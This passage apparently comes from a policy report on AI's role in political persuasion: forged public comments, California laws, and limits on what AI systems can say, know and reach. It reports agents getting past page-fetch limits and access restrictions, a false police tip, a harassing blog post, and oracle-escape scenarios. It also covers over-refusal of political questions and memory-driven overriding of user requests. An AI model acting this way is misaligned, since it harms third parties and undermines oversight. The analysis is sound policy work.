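It is also not known how many of the named people had agreed to send a letter. The district contacted 172 of them and got five replies. Two people confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of letters sent without consent could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so only about 4 per cent of them would have had to take part to produce 20,000 genuine responses. That is possible, but it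 doesn't explain why three people knew nothing about the letters sent in their names.

Klink said the emails made "a massive difference", though he said so in a sponsored article. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. If two members had changed sides, the vote would have gone the other way, so the emails could have been decisive, but nobody can isolate their effect.

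The evidence that people didn't consent is clearer in the San Francisco Bay Area, where air regulators received emails sent through a different platform, Speak4. According to Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that campaigns for air pollution rules, a watchdog obtained 85 of the emails, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten used people's names without their consent. One of those people, Anthony Clewis, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." Speak4 advertises AI features, but the unauthorized use of names doesn't show that AI wrote the emails.

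The clearest example of machine-written comments is a 2019 test in which a Harvard undergraduate used a text generator to submit 1,001 comments to a government consultation on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes.

### Helped, impersonated or invented

Much of the public argument treats all AI-written letters alike, but they can mislead officials in different ways, or not at all.

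| Who the letter appears to come from | What is false | What a limit on the model can do | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real citizen who used AI to write it | Nothing, if the citizen agrees with it | Stop it only by refusing legitimate help | Accept it |
| A real person who never agreed to it | The claim that this person sent it | Very little, since the model can't check consent | Ask the person, using contact details from an independent source |
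| An invented person | The person's existence | Refuse to invent large numbers of constituents | Check the name and address against official records |

A developer could train its model to refuse a request for 5,000 letters from imaginary residents. This would stop careless users, but a campaign could ask for 5,000 versions of an argument and use ordinary software to add the names afterwards. The campaign could also split the work among many accounts or switch to a model it runs itself. And as the FCC case showed, people can forge comments without a language model.

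Developers can still make such campaigns harder to run by limiting how much text an account can generate and investigating suspicious patterns. These measures might help most against campaigns that invent people, because a large one needs many plausible backgrounds and voices. But only someone outside the conversation with the AI can establish whether Anthony Clewis agreed to send a letter.

Asking people afterwards to confirm their comments doesn't work well. When the South Coast district tried it, fewer than 3 per cent replied. An agency could instead require confirmation before it counts a comment, so that a forged comment is left out if nobody replies. The district is considering a secure comment portal and human verification for all submissions. Human verification alone would be a weak check, since it may show only that some person is present, and one worker could submit hundreds of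 letters under different names. A confirmation email would also fail if the campaign had supplied the address.

Even good identity checks cannot prevent some kinds of AI influence. In earlier experiments, chatbots persuaded people to sign real petitions, and those signatures would pass any such check. A real supporter may also click "send" on a letter without reading it. Officials can usefully learn from this that the person was willing to click, but the letter's length and detail suggest a stronger commitment.

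Checking commenters' identities also has drawbacks. California currently allows people to comment at local public meetings anonymously or under an alias, which matters to a tenant criticising a landlord or an employee criticising a local company. An agency could still consider the arguments in anonymous comments but exclude those comments when it reports how many people support a proposal.

### Detectors and the new California laws

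Software that recognises AI writing can wrongly flag many comments that people wrote, though it seems like an easier solution than identity checks. In their Brookings article, Kreps and Kriner cited detectors that were almost 90 per cent accurate. If an agency receives 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them written by AI, a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time for both kinds will flag 900 AI comments and 900 human ones, so half of the flagged comments will be from people.

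Detectors have improved since then, and the one that Russell and colleagues used on newspapers rarely mistook human writing for AI text. But in Schneier on Security's *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, Schneier and Sanders argue that if a letter expresses what a real person thinks, it shouldn't matter whether AI helped to write it. Better accuracy can't answer this objection, because even a perfect detector would flag a letter that an immigrant translated with AI and miss a forged one written without it.

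On 30 September 2026, California's governor approved a law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), that prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency. It also states that AI systems are not "persons" entitled to take part in public consultations. People may still use AI for their own submissions if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation".

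The law's main prohibition fits impersonation and invention well, but violations may be hard to prove. An agency would have to show that someone used AI and knew the letter was false. In the FCC case, investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of their contractors' fraud. Schneier and Sanders wanted a stricter standard, under which organisations would be responsible for avoiding even the "unknowing" use of AI impersonation on their behalf.

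SB 1159 also lets agencies use detection tools that an earlier law requires AI developers to provide. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes these tools as covering audio, images and video. They may help an agency spot a fake speaker at an online hearing, but they won't identify an AI-written letter. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, feared that officials could wrongly dismiss people's comments or records requests as AI-generated. In response, the committee added the protection for people who use AI themselves, but SB 1159 gives no number for "ordinary participation".

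A second law, AB 1736, applies whether or not a campaign uses AI. California already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from sending state officials messages in the names of invented people, or of real people without their consent. The new law, signed on 13 July according to the Assembly Committee on Elections, extends the ban to companies that employ lobbyists. The state has brought only one case under the old rules, and it ended in a $2,000 fine in 2012. The rules cover only lobbying of state government, so they probably would not apply to campaigns aimed at regional air districts.

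### Help for people without a lobbyist

The best argument for allowing AI-written letters is that wealthy organisations already have people to write for them. Objector's founders, a couple in Kent, estimated that they spent hundreds of hours learning the planning system to oppose the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque. AI could write for someone with a full-time job, a disability or little English. The estimate that AI-written complaints won compensation more often suggests that such help can get results.

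Schneier and Sanders accept this benefit but expect powerful organisations to gain more. A chatbot can tell a tenant which legislator matters, but it can't get her a private meeting or finance the legislator's next campaign. If influence depends on access or money, help with writing is less useful to her than to a company that already has both.

Her advantage may also shrink as others adopt the same tools. Once everyone uses AI, officials may stop treating a well-argued letter as a sign of commitment. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to rely more on polls and town meetings. Polls can represent people who never write letters, but meetings favour those with free evenings, transport and childcare. Schneier and Sanders therefore recommend childcare at public meetings and paid leave to testify, which would help regardless of how good AI becomes.

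AI's benefit is more likely to last where officials judge letters by their content instead of counting them. If a resident uses AI to explain that a proposed building would block the only wheelchair route to a clinic, the planning authority learns something useful from that one letter and almost nothing more from a thousand reworded copies. Yet even useful letters can skew a decision, because AI helps only the people who write. Existing neighbours know about a planning application, but the people who might live in the new homes usually don't.

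### Lobbying by AI companies

AI companies can influence policy by hiring lobbyists, meeting officials and funding political groups, as other industries do, without any output from their models. In 2026, for example, Microsoft and other companies objected to the US government's procurement rules on political neutrality in AI.

The industry also put money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that opposes strict AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

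These sums show how much the donors were willing to spend, but not how many votes or laws the money changed. Together they equal only about 1 per cent of the total forecast for political advertising in the midterms, but a group can concentrate its money on a few races. Legislators might also become more cautious about AI bills because they fear hostile ads, even if the group never runs any.

No restriction on a chatbot's answers would affect this spending. Schneier and Sanders propose limits on political contributions and fuller disclosure of who funds lobbying, whether or not the lobbying uses AI. Contribution limits face a legal obstacle in the United States, where federal courts have struck down caps on donations to groups that spend independently of candidates. Disclosure is easier to achieve and would at least let voters see when an ad about crime or taxes comes from a group whose main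 concern is AI regulation.

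## Limiting what a system can say

Identity checks and spending rules restrict the people who use AI. A developer can also restrict the system's output, for example by allowing only yes-or-no answers, shortening replies, requiring accurate claims or blocking political subjects. Experiments and audits show that several of these limits reduce influence, but none eliminates it. Most also make the system less useful, and a limit does little against a campaign that can remove it.

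### A fixed list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a system with very strictly limited output, the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent, gets its highest reward by escaping human control, and has at least one possible output that would lead people to release it. The designers therefore let it choose only from a list of answers they believe are safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The designers could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

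A reward for good answers makes the oracle useful. Suppose the list contains 100 companies, and the question is whose shares will do best next week. The designers wait a week, rank the companies and give

reward = (number of companies − rank of the chosen company) ÷ (number of companies − 1)

The best choice earns 99 ÷ 99 = 1 and the worst earns 0. When there is no such ranking, as when choosing which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

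The reward for each answer must not depend on anything that happens after later questions. Otherwise the oracle could gain by giving a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

Several oracles can cause the same problem. Each bit has two possible values, so five bits can encode 32 messages. Suppose the designers are confident that all 32 are safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. If they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, the combined answer is one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 longer messages, and they can't be confident that all of these are safe. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. They can avoid this by checking the first oracle's answer, then rewarding that oracle and shutting it down before they ask the second. But this works only for questions that split into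 parts people can check separately.

A list of safe answers limits how many different messages the oracle can send, but not the effect of people acting on them. Suppose ten million voters each ask whether to support a candidate, and the oracle gives them all the same one-bit answer, "yes" or "no". If 1 per cent of them follow it against their own leaning, 100,000 votes change.

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted to stop an oracle from escaping, not from influencing the public, so this doesn't refute them. They also warn against questions whose answers can make themselves come true, as when a prediction that a share will rise prompts investors to buy it. They think the best questions are those whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. "Which candidate will win?" could fail that test, because voters may desert a candidate the oracle predicts will lose.

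A one-word answer can also be harder to question than a long one because it gives no reasons. A party's name is enough to convey a slant. According to *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds*, popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for.

The main drawback of a fixed list of answers is that the system can't explain anything, which rules out most of what people use chatbots for. Ordinary software can reliably enforce the limit by discarding any output that isn't on the list. But the owner can lengthen the list, and users can get around the limit by asking more questions, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of about a million possibilities.

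### Shorter and slower replies

A milder limit restricts throughput, the amount of text a system delivers in a given time. Hackenburg and colleagues held some AI systems to the pace of elite debaters in their experiments with expert persuaders. The unrestricted systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. The restricted systems had targets of 51 words per reply and 92 seconds to answer, and in practice averaged 55 words. Against debaters who had trained with the researchers' coaching tool, the AI's lead fell from 4.1 points to zero (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6).

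The restricted AI was still persuasive. It tied with the coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points. Its conversations lasted between six and seven exchanges, about as long as the unrestricted ones, so it wrote roughly 350 words per conversation instead of 1,900. The limit removed about four-fifths of the text but only about 30 per cent of the persuasive effect.

The number of factual claims may explain this. Across the groups of persuaders, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim added less than the one before. The limit cut the number of claims by about two-thirds, which would then have removed the ones that mattered least. But the researchers changed length and delay together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The delay may have given people time to think of objections.

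The restriction also made the conversations less informative. Participants' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned were both about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Limiting replies to 51 words would be a bigger loss for someone who wants a contract explained. A developer could apply the limit only to political conversations, but the software would then have to recognise them.

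Telling a model to be brief didn't reliably work. Some models regularly wrote too much and others too little, so the researchers recalculated the requested length every day:

next request = (target − share collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

If the first 40 per cent of the planned messages averaged 60 words, for example, the next request would be for (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. This brought the overall average close to the target but did not control the length of any single message. A developer could enforce a firm maximum with software that counts words, but this might cut replies off mid-sentence.

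The company that runs the chatbot can lift either limit, and it has a commercial reason to do so, since few customers would wait a minute and a half for each reply. The limits also apply to each conversation separately, so a chatbot that writes at a debater's pace can still talk with a million people at once.

### One message instead of a conversation

A developer could also let a system write a single text but not reply to the reader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Some participants read a 200-word message on a political issue, while others discussed the issue with an AI model. The conversation moved opinions 2.9 points more than the message when the model was GPT-4o, and 3.6 points more when it was GPT-4.5.

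A single message has between 66 and 71 per cent of the effect of a conversation, so limiting a system to single messages would remove only about a third of its influence.

The experiments also suggest why so much of the effect remains. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. The model was most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, which it can put in a leaflet as well as in a conversation. That instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

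Limiting conversation gives a system fewer opportunities to persuade users, but it also prevents them from asking what a claim means or where it comes from, and leaves them fewer opportunities to object.

Developers can't impose this limit, or any other, on a model that someone else runs. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a good laptop, and had it generate at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model then picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, equal to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

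The second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, so the method still required data and a commercial service. A campaign with both could avoid the restrictions on ordinary chatbots.

### Requiring accurate claims

An accuracy rule restricts the content of an answer but not its length or form. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule as part of four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed it. They then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it.

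With permission to lie, the standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. A version without OpenAI's safeguards had similar effects. The researchers then told the standard model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Arguing for a theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one lowered it by 11.0 points, which was not detectably less than before.

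The instruction worked partly by stopping the model from promoting the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, the model often argued against the theory once it began to list accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Where the model did promote the theory, it had only 64 per cent of its usual effect.

The remaining effect shows the weakness of an accuracy rule, since a model can still mislead people by selecting true facts, which is called paltering. Even without the rule, most of the model's claims in favour of the theories were accurate. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations without the rule, belief rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as across all of them. The rule may therefore have helped by making the model add context or hedge, as well as by removing false claims.

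In the last experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they told the models to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Its claims that were false | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
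| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 behaved as though it had an accuracy rule of its own, and usually argued against the theory instead. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, although the other three developers had not done so. Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini but raised belief at least as much, which again suggests that a model can persuade people without telling many lies.

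An accuracy rule will probably limit persuasion less in ordinary politics than with conspiracy theories. The researchers' fact-checking software rated 91 per cent of the participants' conspiracy theories as false, so a model that had to stick to the truth had little evidence to use in arguing for them. Someone arguing for or against a basic income has plenty of true facts to choose from. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This suggests that banning lies would do little to make political arguments less persuasive.

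The most persuasive systems tend to be less accurate. In a 2025 study, the share of accurate claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. The errors seem to result from making more claims, and don't seem to be what makes the systems persuasive. A rule requiring accuracy would still protect people from believing those errors, even if it barely changed how many people a campaign won over.

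False beliefs also seem to spread less readily than corrections. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, which could be due to chance. This suggests that people are more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe, although nobody published the posts.

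This limit reduces usefulness the least, since the model remained almost as good at correcting false beliefs. A strict version would interfere with satire, fiction and practice debates, and a model can follow it only as far as it knows what is true. The operator can remove the instruction by deleting a sentence from the system prompt. Building the rule into a model's training makes it harder to remove, but further training can undo that too, as the researchers showed by stripping the safeguards from GPT-4o.

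### Refusing political subjects

Developers can also block whole subjects, as several did before the 2024 elections. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, asked three chatbots questions about the European Parliament and US presidential elections. Google's Gemini answered only 2 per cent of them, while ChatGPT answered most. Microsoft's Copilot blocked 93 per cent of the questions about the European election in English but only 23 per cent in Greek.

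The researchers repeated some of the questions three months later. Copilot now blocked about 30 per cent of them in each of the four languages they tried, down from 90 per cent in English. They had come across the change by chance.

A product may also refuse questions in only one of its versions. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections* (2026) reports that, on its website, ChatGPT refused 10 per cent of questions about the European election. It refused none through the programming interface, which other companies use to build their own products.

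Companies have since moved towards answering. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found in June that Gemini answered questions about elections, though Google's default search still showed no AI text in response to them. OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals as a fault when they test their models for political bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also counts them as a fault, and reports that five leading models declined between 1 and 10 per cent of political requests.

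Models are much more likely to refuse when asked to take a position. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found refusal rates on abortion of 7 per cent for GPT, 92 per cent for Claude and 100 per cent for Google's Gemma. GPT and Claude never refused on climate change. Someone has to decide which subjects are too contested for a model to answer, and developers evidently disagree.

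The case for refusing is that a wrong or slanted answer can do harm shortly before a vote. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Stanusch and colleagues argue that strict and consistent blocking is safer than almost none, unless a company has other effective safeguards.

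Refusing political questions also withholds good answers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) argues that models can help the democratic process if they answer accurately and impartially. In NPR's test, chatbots debunked most of the foreign propaganda, which they could not have done if they had refused to answer.

Yamil Velez, one of the researchers behind the stealth persuasion experiment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people should consider what voters would do without AI tools, since few would spend hours researching candidates in a county clerk's office. He said he would have recommended an internet search a year earlier, but AI tools had become increasingly accurate. He also warned that the tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal.

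The dilemma is worst in judicial races and other little-known contests, where voters would benefit most from a good answer but also know the least, which makes a slanted answer harder to resist.

A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by replacing only some of the model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now takes American voting deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with election officials, and vote counts from the Associated Press. This is a sensible way to handle questions with an official answer, though it doesn't help someone who asks which candidate has the better housing policy.

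OpenAI also restricts certain uses instead of the whole subject of politics. It bans political ads and mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, but lets people discuss politics. This keeps the chatbot more useful, but requires detecting which users are running a campaign.

A model's refusals can serve a political aim. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines how refusals reproduce authoritarian control of information. Three models, including the Chinese systems DeepSeek and Kimi, refused 20.6 per cent of the requests that they themselves had classified as unlikely to mobilise people. They refused some ordinary criticism even though they could evidently tell it from a call to action. A rule against political subjects helps a government when it keeps a model silent about that government's failures, even though the rule may look neutral.

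### Labels and stated intentions

Developers can build their products to label text as written by AI, although such a label is not an architectural limit. The law increasingly requires these labels. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

Such labels don't seem to make AI less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some a label naming a human expert, and some no label. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. The difference in effect between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 2.0), although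 almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same in conversations. They had 1,500 adults in the UK talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label based on the EU's design. The label gave people no new information, since at least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

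A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. The effect fell by about half, to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. People apparently need to know what the chatbot is trying to do, rather than that it is a chatbot.

Participants who were shown the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr worry that this reaction could deter governments and other organisations from using chatbots to inform people. However, the participants had just read that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its purpose, so the experiment can't show whether they would judge a campaign that was open about its purpose as harshly.

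The protection may also weaken as people get used to such notices. And a notice that discloses intentions would not reveal a slant that a developer introduced by accident.

Labels are easy to lose. The banner disappears when a user copies an answer into a post, and Bernard notes that a determined person can remove the hidden marks that some companies add to AI-generated images. Users must also rely on a campaign to disclose its intentions honestly, because only the people running the chatbot know its full instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit.

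## Limiting what a system can know and reach

Even when developers don't restrict what an AI system can say, they can limit what it reads, such as personal data, earlier conversations and the live web. This makes it harder for the system to tailor its words to a particular person. Developers can also limit its use of tools, websites and social media accounts, so that it depends on people to pass its words on.

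On the internet, what a system can know and what it can reach overlap, because it has to send a request to read a page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation that runs Wikipedia found heavy traffic from AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. It said this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. A web address can also contain text, so an agent allowed to open any page can send a site's owner a short message by putting it in the address it requests.

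### How much do personal data add?

The best-known evidence that personal data make AI more persuasive comes from an experiment in which 820 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) found that when GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, their odds of moving towards its side were 81.7 per cent higher than after a debate with a person. For example, if half of the people who debated a person moved towards their opponent's side, 64.5 per cent of those who debated GPT-4 with this information would do so. Without the information, GPT-4's lead over people was smaller and could have been due to chance.

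The two figures don't show that the data produced most of the advantage, because both compare GPT-4 with people. Measuring what the data added requires comparing GPT-4's performance with and without them. The two versions can perform similarly even if only one clearly beats the humans.

Larger studies directly tested whether information about the reader makes messages more persuasive, and found little effect. In one experiment, described by Jones and Bergen, Hackenburg and Margetts had a model write messages about four political issues, with more or less information about each reader's background and politics. The messages changed agreement by around 6 per cent compared with a control group, and extra information made no difference. On that evidence, a developer would not have reduced the effect by withholding the data.

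Hackenburg and colleagues tried harder to make personalisation work in their 2025 experiments with almost 77,000 people. They used three methods:

- They told the model in its prompt to tailor its arguments to the user.
- They trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which included the participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it, and facts such as age, education and party.
- They gave the same kinds of information to the second model that chose among possible replies, but only for a random half of conversations, so that they could measure the difference.

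*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, calls the resulting gain comparatively small, while *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) counts personalisation in that study as ineffective.

Studies therefore disagree partly because they compared different things. The quality of the generic message also matters. A personalised message can easily beat a poor generic one, but according to the survey, Hackenburg and Margetts compared theirs with a well-crafted one. If the best argument for a policy is the same for most people, knowing someone's age doesn't help a model find a better one.

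The kind of data may also matter. Jones and Bergen report that readers found an advertisement slightly more persuasive when it was matched to their openness, a personality trait, which might mean that psychological data are more useful than demographic data. They consider that conclusion premature because the studies differ in many other ways. The advertising study also measured how persuasive people found the message, rather than whether it changed their minds.

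Withholding a file about the user from a chatbot may matter even less in a conversation, because the user supplies much of the relevant information. Someone who objects that a basic income would cost too much has told the chatbot which argument to answer, and a developer can't withhold that objection without preventing the chatbot from reading the user's message.

Personal data can also make a message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. The benefit of tailoring therefore depends on how often the system guesses correctly. For example, if a correct guess adds 1 point to the effect and a wrong guess subtracts 2, the system has to be right more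 than two-thirds of the time for tailoring to help on average.

The survey argues that whether personalisation works is the wrong question, because a system with personal data can always ignore them and send the generic message. The best use of the data therefore can't be worse than not having them. In the experiments, the methods researchers have tried gained little on average. A better method could gain more. That possibility is a reason to limit access to personal data before anyone finds such a method, but it isn't evidence that personalisation has a large effect now.

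All these experiments gave the message to a fixed group of people, so they did not test another use of personal data, choosing the audience. If a campaign can afford to reach 10,000 people and wins over half of the undecided voters among them, it gains 500 votes when 10 per cent are undecided. If it can use data to pick a group in which 30 per cent are undecided, the same message gains 1,500. Keeping the data from the model would not prevent this if the campaign had its own list of people to target, just as advertisers can choose an audience without changing a chatbot's answers.

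### What a system remembers

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now keep information about their users from one conversation to the next. According to *PersistBench* (2026), software usually extracts short statements about the user, after each message in ChatGPT and at the end of each session in Claude. When the user asks something new, many systems add all of these statements to the prompt. The model can't use facts it never receives, so a developer can impose a firm limit by leaving the statements out.

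*PersistBench* tests for two unwanted effects of these lists. In cross-domain leakage, a fact from one part of someone's life affects an answer about another, for example when a remembered illness changes the advice a model gives about a job. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model agrees with the user because of what it has stored about them. A person who once mentioned supporting a party might get a friendlier account of that party's tax plan without asking for one, and would have little reason to suspect that another user would get a different account.

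Memory can also have the opposite effect, leading an assistant to resist what its user asks for. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examined assistants that used a user's history as grounds for contesting or redirecting the user's current request. For example, a user who had spent months regretting angry emails might ask for another one. When assistants openly resisted such requests, fewer people completed the task, but those who did sent messages that matched their instructions. When assistants substituted something else, people still finished the task, but what they sent was less faithful to what they had asked for. Open resistance at least lets users see that the assistant disagrees and overrule it. Substitution is closer to slanted editing, because the recipient reads the assistant's choice under the user's name.

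Other researchers are designing memory specifically for persuasion. *MERIT* (2026) organises a persuader's records of each persona into four parts: past sessions, the persona's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked, and how the persona makes concessions. The persuader keeps these records across conversations that span several years. The last two parts record how someone responds to pressure, which goes well beyond the age or party that earlier studies supplied. But because personas are only descriptions of people, the paper can't establish how real people would respond over the same period.

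*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a model that adapts its persuasion to users' physiological signals without telling them. A rule that withheld names, ages and voting records would not cover this kind of personal data.

The evidence that memory makes an AI system more persuasive over time is still weak. In the eight-week field experiment, opinions did not keep moving over time, though the chatbot seldom reached its topic. A useful test would be to switch memory off for a random half of an ordinary assistant's users and compare the two groups' opinions a year later. Until someone does this, the case for limiting memory rests more on leakage and substitution than on any measured gain in persuasive power.

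Banning memory completely would be inconvenient. A user with a nut allergy would have to mention it every time they asked for a recipe. A developer could instead keep separate memories for separate purposes, so that the system used the allergy when suggesting recipes but not when answering questions about farm subsidies. That would preserve most of the benefit of memory, but software would have to decide which subject a question belonged to, and some questions belong to several.

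### Cutting off the live web

A model that can't search the web can't retrieve pages that propagandists or advertisers planted there. It also can't retrieve news that a candidate has withdrawn, a court has struck down a law or a polling place has moved. It may still answer from training data that are months or years old and include state media. Cutting off the web therefore replaces the influence of web pages with that of training data, which is harder to inspect because the answer has no links to check.

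Limiting a system to a short list of chosen sources, like the official voting information that ChatGPT uses, leaves it with more information than blocking all sources would. But on disputed subjects such as rent control, whoever chooses the list gains influence over the answers.

### Acting on real websites

When a chatbot can only answer questions, a person has to decide that an answer is worth posting, printing or sending. An agent with a web browser can publish text without that decision, before anyone has read it, and far more often than a person would.

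Anthropic has documented several unintended cases. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company says that on 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, from a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, almost 12 weeks later. They then found the tip in the website's records. It had gone to spam and never reached them.

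The false tip misled nobody, but not because Claude held back. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour elsewhere. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and ran commands on a server through a flaw in the server's software. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune, the company attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

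The link-shortening case shows that a list of permitted addresses does not always separate reading from acting. A short link hides its destination, so a filter has to follow the link before it can check it against the list. A weak filter can fail even if the model has no goal of influencing anyone and is only completing its task.

An earlier case had more serious effects. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model was running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models, so the rate of about one run in five is weak evidence about ordinary use.

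Both organisations responded by restricting internet access. The institute no longer provides it by default in its cybersecurity tests, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic is also changing Claude's training, which it says should "reduce the likelihood" of such behaviour. Disconnecting a test computer from the internet rules out a false tip, as long as the disconnection works.

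Restricting agents to imitation websites suits evaluations, which don't need to reach real people. Customers, however, buy agents to book travel, fill in forms and answer messages. For these tasks, a developer could let an agent read freely but require a person's approval before it submits anything. Waiting for approval would remove some of the speed that makes agents useful, and testers who use only imitation websites may learn less about how agents behave on real ones.

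### The attack on a software maintainer

Publishing without a human relay can also harm a particular person. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun because the project required a human who could show they understood each change. The account responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom".

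In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent researched his earlier work, searched the internet for personal information, and mixed what it found with invented details. The agent needed web access to make the attack specific to him and a blog to publish it. Willison (2026), an independent developer, also concluded that the account ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers.

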